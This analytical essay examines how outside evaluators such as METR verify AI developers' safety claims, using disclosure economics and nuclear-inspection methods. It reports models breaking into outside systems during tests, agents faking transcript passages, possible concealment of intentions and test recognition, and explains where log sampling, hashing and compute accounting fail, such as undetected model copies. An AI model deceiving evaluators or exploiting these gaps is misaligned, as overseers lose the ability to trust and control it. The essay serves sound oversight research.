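METR's 2025 evaluation of GPT-5 shows how simple such a record can be. Answering a reader on the forum LessWrong, Lucas Sato of METR listed three redactions: details and wording of the "assurance checklist" that OpenAI had answered, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report shared with OpenAI on August 1. Sato said none of them had affected METR's conclusions. The items are mundane, so a reader who sees the list no longer has to wonder whether METR left out something alarming.

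The AI Evaluator Forum's standard, AEF-1, is meant to make this kind of openness routine. It sets minimum conditions for an outside evaluator's independence, access and transparency. A shared standard also helps evaluators negotiate. An evaluator that insists on disclosing refusals may lose the work to one that doesn't, but this is less likely if both follow the same minimum. But the forum has no power over developers or over evaluators who ignore the standard.

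METR set out its own approach on October 14, 2026. According to its November summary, METR keeps the right to disclose whether the developer used its redaction rights and whether any finding depended significantly on redacted information. The second disclosure is more useful, because a report with fifty trivial cuts may be more trustworthy than one with a single important cut.

METR still has to judge what counts as significant. Readers who are told that a conclusion depends on hidden evidence also don't know whether that evidence would make them more or less worried. METR could often tell them which in a sentence, for example, that the redacted forecasts showed faster progress than the published ones. Readers would learn quite a lot from this, with fairly little revealed to competitors.

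### What a reader can infer from silence

Economists have studied when people can infer what a company is hiding from its silence. Suppose a developer has run a safety test with a score between 0 (terrible) and 1 (excellent), and every score is equally likely. The developer can only publish the true score or stay silent. It wants readers to think as well of it as possible, and they know it ran the test.

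If every developer stayed silent, readers would assume an average score of 0.5, so a developer with a higher score would gain by publishing it. Readers would then realize that silence meant a score below 0.5 and assume 0.25, the average of the remaining scores. Now a developer with 0.4 would gain by publishing too. The reasoning repeats until only a developer with a score of zero has nothing to gain from publishing. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of this argument in 1981. It suggests that developers will disclose voluntarily, as long as everyone knows the evidence exists and nobody can fake it.

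In 1985, Ronald Dye explained why companies often stay silent all the same. Readers may not know whether the company has any evidence. Let *q* be the probability that the developer has no score to report, and suppose that a developer with a score publishes it only if it is at least *t*. Readers who see silence have to average over two possibilities. With probability *q* there is no score, and their best guess is 1/2. With probability (1 − *q*)*t* there is a score below *t*, and its average is *t*/2. Their estimate after silence is therefore

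[*q*/2 + (1 − *q*)*t*²/2] / [*q* + (1 − *q*)*t*]

A developer whose score is exactly *t* does equally well by publishing or staying silent, so this estimate must equal *t*. Rearranging gives

(1 − *q*)*t*² + 2*qt* − *q* = 0

and the positive solution is

*t* = √*q* / (1 + √*q*)

If *q* = 0.25, then *t* = 0.5/1.5, or one third, so developers with scores in the lowest third hide them. Half of the silent developers have nothing to report and the other half are hiding a bad score, and readers cannot tell them apart. Even if *q* is only 0.01, the lowest 9 percent of scores stay hidden.

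A record of refused requests removes this doubt. Suppose a reviewer asks for the results of the developer's tests for sabotage. If the developer replies that it never ran any, the reviewer can publish that answer, which readers will want to know. If it replies that it has results but won't share them, readers know that the evidence exists. For that item, *q* is now zero, and readers can again take silence as a sign of bad news. A reviewer who writes only that "some information was unavailable" leaves *q* unchanged.

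A developer can have an innocent reason to withhold results. Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983 that when disclosure has a downside, some results stay hidden even if everyone knows they exist. Suppose publishing sets the developer back by *c*, perhaps because competitors learn something. It will then publish only if its score minus *c* is at least the score readers would assume if it stayed silent. If scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the lowest score it publishes, *t*, satisfies *t* − *c* = *t*/2, so *t* = 2*c*. When *c* is 0.1, scores below 0.2 stay hidden. The developer's concern about competitors may be genuine, but acting on it also hides the worst results. A record of refusals can't fix this by itself. A reviewer who has seen the evidence can do more by stating whether it is consistent with the published conclusion.

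All of this depends on readers drawing the right inference from missing information, and many don't. In a laboratory experiment published in 2021, Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin found that people were not suspicious enough when someone withheld a number. Reviewers should therefore state what a refusal implies close to the conclusion it affects.

### A pilot that companies could leave silently

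With its Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026), METR tried to give developers less control over publication. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) described a plan to assess each company as a whole at regular intervals and combine the results into public reports on the industry. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot.

METR first wrote a private report for each company. Each company then decided which of its non-public facts METR could publish, and METR wrote a public report that did not need any company's approval. METR sent the companies a draft one week before publication to notify them, and made minor edits in response to their comments. Some earlier agreements had required METR to submit reports for approval. METR calls the new terms a meaningful improvement, which seems fair because no participant could block the whole report.

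Until a company approved the release of its first non-public fact, it could still withdraw from the report for any reason without the public finding out. It could apparently read METR's private report about it before deciding. The published report names four companies, and readers can't tell whether a fifth declined to take part, was never invited, or withdrew after a bad result.

This closely resembles the problem Dye described. Suppose readers think there is an even chance that a company missing from the report never took part. Then *q* = 0.5 and *t* is about 0.41, so a company whose results fell in the bottom 41 percent would look better if it left. Real companies have other reasons to stay, such as their relationship with METR, but under these terms the public would not know if one had left.

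METR offered the companies the option to withdraw silently, partly to protect its working relationships with them, and it may have needed to do so to recruit all four. The concession was reasonable for a pilot but would be a mistake in a regular exercise. METR has tentatively planned a similar process for late 2026, and it could solve most of the problem by naming the participants at the start.

Companies could also redact or anonymize any non-public information about themselves. METR noted a redaction only when it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, a judgment it admits was subjective. Several interesting details that supported its main claims were removed without a note. METR also set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions. So when METR says it left out nothing else important, readers are relying on its judgment of what was important. METR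 could easily have published the number of passages each company removed.

METR also disclosed that it had sometimes left out claims that would have made a company look bad, because it could not defend them firmly and they had little bearing on the main assessment. Dropping weak, minor claims is ordinary editing, but METR may have held unflattering claims to a higher standard than flattering ones. Readers can't check this because they don't see the claims it dropped.

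METR also tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety, which probably made it easier for them to take part together. But a regulator or a large customer would want to know which company has the weakest monitoring, and the fear of coming last might have pushed that company to improve. METR says that it stands by its conclusions and that future assessments should have clearer standards for what developers disclose to the assessor and the public.

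### How fast Anthropic's research is speeding up

METR had much deeper access in its November 2026 assessment of Anthropic, and the redactions were much heavier. METR described the access as unprecedented, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Anthropic shared measurements from different stages of training, scores for internal models, and forecasts for a future model. It could decline individual requests (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*), but METR alone controlled its methods and conclusions. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models.

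Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

The main public evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable choices in the analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that most of these fit the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'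 models. An unusually slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 could also make the later increase look bigger than it was.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speedup. It guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80 percent, though other factors probably mattered a lot in late 2025. The public evidence for that share is rather weak. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to program, but now tried far more ideas with AI help. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal polls, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, which METR treated as very loose evidence. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of training, though researchers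 described "signs of life" (Bot Mutiny).

METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It had seen but could not describe:

- key intermediate measures
- estimates of algorithmic progress, meaning gains from better methods rather than more computing
- details of bottlenecks and forecasts

METR adds that some redactions are hard to describe clearly without giving away what they protect.

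The published benchmark analysis is consistent with almost anything from a slight acceleration to a near tripling of the rate of progress. METR's judgment that the rate has about doubled therefore rests partly on evidence that readers can't see. Readers depend even more on METR to judge whether progress will keep accelerating. According to Mowshowitz's summary, METR found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but he points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. This may be the most important claim in the assessment for anyone deciding how urgently to act, and outsiders have almost no way to check it. Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that the full case is stronger than the published one. That is possible, but METR also found much of the redacted evidence hard to interpret.

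The disclosed evidence was valuable. As Mowshowitz explains, graphing the internal models alongside the public ones refutes the argument that progress had jumped once, with the Mythos model, and otherwise continued at the old rate. Someone looking only at the public models could make that argument.

METR also disclosed that, midway through the process, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing between capabilities and safety. METR had not yet reached any conclusion about the split. A company surely has some record of how its computers are used, so readers can rule out a lack of evidence as the reason. They might reasonably lower their estimate of the share that goes to safety, but only slightly, because Anthropic could also have wanted to keep the figures from competitors. METR also disclosed that one of its team members had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and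 that a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. It added that criticizing redactions could affect its future access to companies.

On the same day, METR published *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), a companion review that covers the August report. METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on July 15 were low, but thought those models might plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

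Brinsa compares the public version of the August report with the private one, which METR had read and which was less certain. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and thought this more likely too high than too low, but added that the overall speedup might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

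The public sentence was defensible, but it hid how close Anthropic thought it was to the threshold. Only someone who had read both versions could have pointed this out, and the publication terms, though restrictive, allowed METR to do so.

News coverage left out some of these qualifications. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic is developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year ago, without mentioning that the claim was limited to well-specified tasks. METR had put its statement about redactions at the top of the assessment, which is probably the most a reviewer can do.

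### Open evidence or confidential evidence

In September, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, had argued that outside reviewers should publish much more. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) says that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and that companies' safety claims are mostly too vague to verify or disprove. Cotra therefore argues that reviewers should behave more like scientists, investigating open questions and publishing as much of their evidence as they can. Readers would still have to trust that reviewers weren't lying, but they could form their own views on the difficult judgments.

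Cotra expects companies to benefit because they learn about each other's safety methods mainly from public documents, since sharing them privately is socially and legally difficult. Scientists outside the companies, who have less to gain from moving fast, could also join the discussion. Readers could judge the reviewers too, so a company would find it harder to get away with hiring a friendly one. Cotra accepts that reviewers can't publish everything. For example, METR left its prompts and code out of its Hugging Face report.

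Anthropic justifies confidentiality by arguing that some safety information would help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive. In October, it presented outside evaluators as the solution because they can see this information and then share evidence and reasoned conclusions with the public. It said the redactions in the November assessment were aimed at confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions on the same grounds but acknowledged that they made METR's work harder to check.

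This argument is only partly commercial. Anthropic has called for companies to slow down, and publishing a recipe for faster research would speed them up. Cotra's point that companies learn from public documents strengthens the argument, since a competitor can learn a training trick from a public report as easily as a monitoring method.

The two kinds of evidence may need different publication rules. If a reviewer finds that a company's monitors miss a certain kind of misbehavior, the reviewer should normally publish the finding once the company has fixed the problem, so that other companies can fix their own monitors. Estimates of algorithmic progress are a harder case. Publishing how much a company has gained reveals far less than publishing the method behind the gain, but competitors might still infer that a line of research is worth pursuing. Anthropic could perhaps allow METR to publish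 such figures as broad ranges, or after a delay of several months.

Withholding evidence from the public also leaves open who else should see it. On November 27, Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic for the full report. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland refused on December 4. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, wrote that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but could not provide the omitted information. White accepted that the omission made METR's work hard to verify and called it a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess.

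Byrne (2026) replied the same day, under the same title, and asked for a confidential copy by December 11. Byrne recognized the case for not publishing commercially sensitive material, but argued that Anthropic could still show it to a committee in confidence.

Byrne seems to have the better argument on this point. Anthropic's stated reason concerns what other AI developers would do with the information, and a parliamentary committee is not an AI developer. The report might leak, but Anthropic could reduce that risk by letting members read it in a supervised room. Members might still struggle with evidence that left METR's researchers unsure. Mowshowitz would accept the redactions if that were the only way to get the report, but also wants the US Congress to see the full version, by subpoena if necessary.

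A second team of evaluators could read it too. If that team published only whether it agreed with METR and how confident it was, competitors would learn almost nothing new, and the public would no longer depend on one organization's judgment.

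## Checking declarations with the methods of nuclear inspection

Even a committee that read METR's full report would be relying on records that Anthropic made and chose to share. Nuclear inspectors start from much the same position. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons, and its inspectors begin with a declaration that the country wrote. They then check the declaration against evidence that the country would have trouble faking. The IAEA (2022) dates its first field inspection to 1962, so it has had time to learn from some painful failures.

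### How the IAEA tests a declaration

A country keeps accounts of its nuclear material, and each plant has to balance them regularly:

missing material = opening stock + arrivals − departures − closing stock

If nobody has taken anything and every measurement is perfect, the answer is zero. Real measurements contain errors, which matter most at plants that handle powders and liquids. If a plant processes 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1 percent, its accounts could be wrong by 80 kilograms through error alone. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make one bomb (Geist, 2017, *IAEA Sampling Plan*). Measurement error at this plant could therefore hide the loss of enough plutonium for about ten bombs.

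An operator can also make the accounts balance by inventing figures, so inspectors count the items and measure some of them. Geist describes three measurements, each suited to a different way of cheating. A simple detector reading shows whether a container holds any nuclear material, which exposes an empty dummy. A more careful reading shows whether the amount is within about 10 percent of the declared figure, which exposes a partly emptied container. Laboratory analysis is accurate to better than 1 percent and can expose an operator who takes a little from many batches. But it requires a sample of the material, so inspectors can't use it on a sealed fuel assembly.

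Between visits, inspectors use seals and cameras to keep an unbroken record of what they have already established, which the IAEA calls "continuity of knowledge". One common IAEA seal is a small metal cap with random scratches on the inside. Technicians photograph the scratches before the seal goes on and compare them when it comes back, so they can tell if someone has replaced the cap. Seals and cameras save inspectors from measuring everything again on each visit, but they don't stop anyone from taking material.

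These checks cannot detect material that never entered the accounts. To find it, inspectors wipe surfaces with cotton cloths and send the cloths to laboratories that can measure the isotopes in a single microscopic particle. In 2003, Iran delayed inspectors' access to a workshop called Kalaye Electric and extensively renovated it before they could take samples. The samples still contained particles of enriched uranium that did not fit Iran's declaration.

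The IAEA also uses satellite images, trade records and information from other governments. In 1992, its analysis of samples from North Korea suggested that the country had separated plutonium more often than it had declared, and American satellite images pointed to two undeclared waste sites. Neither the samples nor the images came from North Korea's accounts, so falsifying the accounts more carefully would not have helped.

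### How many items to check

Suppose a store holds *N* items and the operator has falsified *d* of them. The inspector checks *n* items at random. Any one falsified item escapes with probability 1 − *n*/*N*, so the chance that all of them escape is about (1 − *n*/*N*)^*d*. The inspector decides what chance of missing every falsified item is acceptable, calls it β, and solves for *n*:

*n* ≈ *N*(1 − β^(1/*d*))

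Suppose ten of 1,000 items are falsified and the inspector accepts a 5 percent chance of missing all ten. The inspector then has to check about 1,000 × (1 − 0.05^(1/10)), or 259 items. This formula slightly overstates the number, but *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* found that the exact answer is at most three items lower in cases that matter for safeguards.

The fewer items the operator has falsified, the more the inspector has to check. If the operator has falsified 100 of the 1,000 items, the inspector needs to check only 30, but if just one is false, the inspector has to check 950.

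Nuclear inspectors can estimate *d* because a bomb needs a certain amount of material. Geist's example is a power plant with 100 fuel assemblies, each containing 5.2 kilograms of uranium-235. For the low-enriched uranium in such fuel, the significant quantity is 75 kilograms, so a cheat would have to replace 15 assemblies with dummies. The IAEA accepts a 50 percent chance of detection for this material, which would need further enrichment before use in a weapon. Inspectors can reach that chance by checking five randomly chosen assemblies. For plutonium and highly enriched uranium, the IAEA wants a 90 percent chance.

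The calculation assumes that the inspector recognizes every false item they check. If the measurement identifies only half of the false items checked, the chance of detection in the 259-item example falls from 95 percent to about 75 percent.

It also assumes that the inspector picks the items. An operator who picks them can offer 259 items that match their declarations, and the chance of detection is then zero however carefully the inspector measures them. The same thing can happen less obviously if the operator learns the selection a day early and has time to put the missing material back.

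An incomplete list is just as much of a problem. If five of the ten false items are not on it, checking 259 items gives about a 78 percent chance of finding at least one of the other five. If all ten are missing, the inspector will find none of them even by checking every item on the list.

This happened to Anthropic in 2026, apparently by accident. On July 30, the company disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. It had searched about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it believed a model could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the search missed a set of transcripts that also involved internet access. Staff found the set in August while assembling transcripts for METR. It contained a fourth incident, which someone reading all 141,000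 original transcripts would not have found.

Anthropic then ran a much wider search, covering about 481 million transcripts. Software flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The review found the same four incidents and no others as serious. The second search is much more reassuring than the first, although Anthropic still chose the records and the search method and used one of its own models to judge the results.

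### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

The IAEA learned the same lesson in Iraq, with much more serious consequences. Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and inspectors regularly visited its declared reactors and fuel. Under the treaty, safeguards cover all nuclear material in a country's peaceful activities, but in practice inspectors mostly checked what countries had declared, and Iraq's declared material was where it was supposed to be.

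After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the UN Security Council gave inspectors far wider powers. Within months, they uncovered a large secret program to enrich uranium. Part of it was in buildings at Tuwaitha that IAEA inspectors had not entered, though they had been visiting the site for years. When a team tried to photograph trucks carrying enrichment equipment away from another site, Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots.

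Inspectors had earlier established only whether any declared material was missing, but governments had treated the findings as if they covered all nuclear material in the country.

The IAEA's board approved a remedy, the Model Additional Protocol, in 1997. Countries that adopt it have to declare much more, including:

- uranium mines
- research on the nuclear fuel cycle, even where it involves no nuclear material
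- factories that make parts for enrichment centrifuges
- every building on a nuclear site
- exports of specialized equipment

A secret program needs people, parts and buildings, and a longer declaration gives inspectors more chances to notice them. For example, a country might forget to explain why its centrifuge factory makes more parts than its declared plants use.

Inspectors can also visit more places, normally with 24 hours' notice. If they are already inspecting a site, they can ask to see another building there with two hours' notice. This doesn't leave much time to move heavy equipment or clean a laboratory.

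Countries had commercial and security secrets to protect, so the Protocol allows "managed access". The host country can cover a machine or keep inspectors out of a room, but it must let them answer the question they came to settle, or make every reasonable effort to satisfy them another way. This is a better model for AI than a general right to refuse access. A developer could hide the details of a training method while still letting a reviewer confirm that a group of computers is running the declared job.

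Short-notice inspections would be useful too. A developer that knows a reviewer will examine its monitoring in six weeks can make sure it works that week. Brundage and colleagues include surprise inspections only in the highest of their four assurance levels, but a request to see the live monitoring queue at two hours' notice seems much less demanding than the rest of that level.

### What inspectors lost in Iran

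The Additional Protocol is voluntary, and in February 2021 Iran stopped applying it. The IAEA's cameras kept recording, but Iran withheld the recordings and said it would hand them over once the United States lifted sanctions. In June 2022 Iran had 27 cameras removed. The IAEA eventually concluded that it had lost continuity of knowledge about Iran's centrifuge production and could not restore it.

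A gap like this is hard to repair because a later visit shows only what is there at the time. If a factory that can make 100 centrifuges a month goes unwatched for 30 months, it could make 3,000. Inspectors who then count 2,000 new machines can't tell whether the factory was idle for ten months or another 1,000 machines are somewhere else, even if they have better access from then on.

Iran also weakened the inspections by changing who could carry them out. In September 2023, it withdrew permission for several of the IAEA's most experienced inspectors assigned to Iran. The agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, said they made up about a third of that core group. Iran's agreement with the agency allows it to reject individuals, and many other inspectors still had permission to visit. But inspectors take years to learn how an enrichment plant normally looks and sounds, so the number of approved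 inspectors is a poor measure of what a team will notice.

Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment sites in June 2025, and Iran then suspended cooperation with the IAEA. In November 2025, the agency reported that it had been unable to verify Iran's stock of highly enriched uranium for five months. Its last estimate was 440.9 kilograms enriched to up to 60 percent, which contains roughly 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities.

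One lesson for AI reviewers is that a record held only by the inspected party is not yet a safeguard, because that party can bargain over access to it. Another is that a right to approve individual reviewers, like the one OpenAI has over Transluce's team, can do more damage than its modest wording suggests. The developer may need this right to keep out someone who works for a competitor, but it would be harder to abuse if the developer had to give a reason for each refusal and the reviewing organization could publish the number of refusals.

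### Accounts and inventories for AI

A developer's equivalent of a nuclear declaration would be a complete inventory of its training runs, saved models and deployments, including internal ones. For each entry, a reviewer would want to know who is responsible, how much computing it used, what tools the model can access and whether it is monitored. Existing risk reports are narrower. Judging by its contents list, the misalignment section of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) concentrates on two models, Mythos 5 and one called Model 2, and gives about a page to the others.

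Reviewers could check such an inventory against the developer's computing the way nuclear inspectors balance accounts. A company with 100,000 AI chips has 72 million chip-hours available in a 30-day month. If its records show 40 million hours of training and experiments, 25 million of serving users, and 6 million when chips were idle or under repair, then 1 million hours, or 1.4 percent, are unaccounted for. Reviewers can then compare the records with electricity use, since busy chips draw more power than idle ones, and with invoices from any cloud companies the developer rents from.

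A million chip-hours might not be enough to train a leading model from scratch, but it would be more than enough to retrain an existing one. As with plutonium, a small percentage of a very large total can be a significant amount. Still, a big undeclared training run would leave a gap in these accounts that the developer would have to explain, and the accounts could be compared with the records of the outside companies that sell the chips and power.

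The accounts help much less in finding an undeclared copy of a model. Nuclear accounting works because plutonium in a secret store has to be missing from somewhere else, unless someone made it in secret. Copying a model's weights takes minutes and leaves the original in place, so the inventory still balances. The copy needs chips to run, but if one eight-chip server is enough, it uses 5,760 chip-hours a month, which is 0.008 percent of this company's total and far too little to stand out.

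A developer that deletes a log and its backups may also leave nothing for reviewers to find, whereas Iran could not remove the uranium particles from a workshop by repainting it. The closest equivalent to a swab sample is a record that the model's activity created on someone else's computer, like the one Hugging Face's systems provided after the July 2026 attack. A model that stays inside its developer's network may never create such a record.

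### Samples and seals for logs

A reviewer can sample logs much as the IAEA samples fuel. A 1982 IAEA manual describes how to choose items at random with a printed table of random numbers, a pocket calculator or a computer. With digital records, the reviewer should generate the random numbers only after the developer has fixed the full list of transcripts and given the reviewer a hash of it. Otherwise the developer could learn which transcripts the reviewer wants and edit them first.

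Choosing *d* is difficult because nobody has worked out a significant quantity for bad transcripts. If a developer has doctored 1,000 transcripts out of a million, the reviewer needs to read about 3,000 to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. If it has doctored ten, the reviewer needs to read about 259,000. Sampling is therefore good at catching widespread falsification, such as a company routinely stripping alarming passages from its logs.

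Random sampling is an impractical way to look for rare incidents. To have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of Anthropic's four incidents among 481 million transcripts, a reviewer would have had to read about 254 million. Searching for suspicious signs is much more practical, but the reviewer needs to know how often the search misses an incident. The reviewer can estimate this by planting realistic examples in the logs without telling the people who run the search. If they find all of 60 planted examples, the reviewer can be 95 percent confident that the search misses fewer than 5 percent of similar incidents. It may still miss kinds of incidents that nobody thought to imitate.

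Tamper-evident logs can do part of the job of seals. Each new record includes a hash of the one before, so changing an old record changes every hash after it. If the developer sends the reviewer the latest hash each evening, a few dozen characters, it can't rewrite that day's log later without being caught. The reviewer doesn't need to see the log at the time. This takes very little effort and reveals almost nothing about the developer's work.

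But a hash only protects what the software wrote down. If a system keeps no logs, there is nothing to seal. Sealing a false entry also doesn't make it true, so even flawless hashing would have preserved the passages that agents faked in the Hugging Face transcripts. A developer could also refuse to hand over a sealed log, as Iran did with its recordings, though the reviewer would still know that the log existed.

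### METR's reviews of Anthropic's declarations

Anthropic's risk reports are the closest thing AI has to a declaration that an outsider examines. METR published four reviews of them between October 2025 and October 20, 2026. It agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion each time, but the evidence available to it varied a great deal.

A small team had about ten weeks for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). In the report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage, partly because Opus 4 was unreliable at long, complex tasks and could not dependably hide its reasoning. METR saw the unredacted report, a draft review by an internal Anthropic team, sample data from alignment tests, and the evidence Anthropic had used to decide that the model was below one of its danger thresholds.

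METR also sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm, including that nobody had trained the model to conceal a dangerous ability and that training had not directly rewarded the model's written reasoning for looking harmless. METR asked Anthropic to let its own employees read the answers. This was a clever precaution, because any employee who knew the truth could then spot a false answer.

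After reading the answers, METR asked for more detail on five points:

- how Anthropic had checked the accuracy of its monitors
- a "deceptive AI" persona that had appeared in early versions of the model
- how much more effective computing had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models
- whether training could have made the model's reasoning less honest
- whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report

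The question about reasoning produced the most useful result. Anthropic had said that training put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. When it checked again, it found that the pressure might not have been negligible and revised parts of the report. The mistake seems to have come from miscommunication within the company. An attestation signed in good faith would have contained the same error, so the follow-up question led to a correction that a penalty for lying would not have.

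METR had less success finding independent evidence. It could not directly verify the computing estimates. It considered testing Anthropic's monitors on transcripts of AI misbehavior that METR had collected, but decided after talking to Anthropic's researchers that the behaviors were too different from those the monitors were meant to detect. It also wanted to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers. Anthropic invited volunteers on its internal messaging system and let METR contact other staff privately, but METR completed only one interview before it published. That employee's account did not substantially contradict the checklist.

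The sampling formula also applies to people. If five out of 100 relevant employees know that an answer is wrong, one interview with a randomly chosen employee has a 5 percent chance of reaching one of them. METR would need about 45 interviews for a 95 percent chance, and more if some of the five kept quiet. Volunteers aren't a random sample, although someone with a concern might be more likely than most to volunteer.

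METR concluded that the risk was low. Over several drafts, the number of significant problems it saw in the report fell from six to three, partly because Anthropic fixed some of them. METR still thought that the model might have learned to hide bad intentions by not stating them in its reasoning, and that it might recognize tests more often than Anthropic believed. METR also recommended that Anthropic do more to record incidents and share them with reviewers, because finding no concerning incidents is weak evidence if incidents weren't properly recorded.

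When METR released the review, it said that it had to assume good faith on many points and that its practices would not hold up against a developer trying to game the process. That puts the review in roughly the position of nuclear inspections before 1991. The process was fairly good at finding mistakes in what Anthropic declared, but nobody had tested whether it would expose a deliberate lie. A developer could allow such a test by agreeing to a practice review in which a few senior staff falsify some of the answers, with the truth revealed at the end.

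The next review, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026), covered a report on Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic again shared the unredacted text and answered a long list of questions. Some answers revealed problems not in the report. For example, a scan for dangerous incentives in the model's training tasks had failed to run on 4 percent of the tasks. Anthropic's staff had looked over the unscanned tasks and thought them no more worrying than the rest, which largely satisfied METR.

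Anthropic also told METR that one of its sabotage tests had methodological flaws that probably made the model look more capable than it was. METR became slightly less worried about that result but slightly more inclined to expect unnoticed flaws in other experiments. This response seems right, because when a nuclear inspector finds one miscounted container, the possibility of errors in the other containers may matter more than the material in that one.

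METR agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it was uncertain about Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals. It was unimpressed by the main evidence about the limits of the model's abilities, a small survey of Anthropic employees. METR (2026) acknowledged in its summary that it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

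METR relied on outside evidence even more heavily when it reviewed what Anthropic's February 2026 report said about AI automating research. Anthropic had counted one missing survey answer as a "no", and the survey was too small and coarsely worded to prove much anyway. METR (2026) wrote that, on the report's evidence alone, it would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low. It accepted the conclusion because its own tests supported it, as did the absence of any public report of the model automating a major field. When METR reviewed a corrected version, it dropped its complaint about how Anthropic presented the evidence but kept its doubts about the analysis.

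Public use gave these two reviews an independent check, somewhat as satellite images do in nuclear inspection. Thousands of people with no connection to Anthropic had tried the model, and the company could not have kept all of them quiet. Reviewers don't have this check when a model is used only inside the company.

By the time of the August 2026 report, Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in one of its safety classifiers, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of the 186-page document. If a reviewer had asked about that classifier during those months, Anthropic would presumably have given a sincere but incorrect answer.

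METR's review of the misalignment section, published on October 20, was the most limited of the four. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Mowshowitz (2026) sums up the result in a heading in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*: METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk was low. In nuclear inspection, this was like reading a declaration closely and checking its arithmetic without visiting the plant. METR's review of the research section two weeks later drew on far more of Anthropic's internal data.

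## Independent tests and the example of defense test offices

A reviewer who only reads a developer's report, as METR did in its lightest review of Anthropic, can find weak arguments but can't add much evidence. A reviewer can add evidence by writing its own tasks, building the environment where the model attempts them, and scoring the results with its own software. It still needs access to the model, but it doesn't have to rely on the developer's account of what the model did.

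Private tasks keep the developer from training the model on the questions, but it also matters who runs the test and who scores it. A developer that runs the test may give the model too little time or poor instructions, and get a reassuringly low score. A developer that scores the results has to decide whether a half-finished attempt counts as a success, and can choose the convenient answer without lying. A reviewer with its own test can also compare several companies' models, which no developer can credibly do with its rivals' models.

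The US Department of Defense has decades of experience with this problem. In 1983, Congress created the post of Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office (DOT&E) oversees tests of whether new weapons work when ordinary troops use them under realistic conditions.

### Why Congress wanted a second opinion

*Independent Weapons Testing Comes Under Fire, Again*, by the watchdog group POGO, says Congress wanted to protect these tests from the officials who buy weapons. Those officials usually want a weapon to go into production, so they have a reason to prefer easy tests.

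In June 1983, Congress's auditors at the Government Accountability Office (GAO) told a Senate committee that the Defense Department's weapons tests were poor. According to GAO's *Adequacy of DOD Operational Test and Evaluation* (1983), the department lacked aerial targets and equipment to imitate enemy electronic warfare, so it was fielding major weapons with little or no knowledge of how well they would perform. GAO also worried that decision-makers gave test results too little weight. *Better Testing to Prevent Shoddy Weapons*, a paper by Foelber, Hamm and Asman from the conservative Heritage Foundation, supported the reform but added that someone also had to be willing to cancel weapons that failed.

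The Sergeant York, a radar-guided anti-aircraft gun, was one of the weapons that worried reformers. The Army put it into production in 1982 even though tests were still revealing serious problems. Congress passed the law creating the Director in September 1983, but the post stayed empty until 1985. The first Director, former test pilot John Krings, oversaw realistic trials of the gun that year and reported that it did not adequately protect friendly troops. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger canceled the gun in August 1985, after the Army had spent about $1.8 billion on it.

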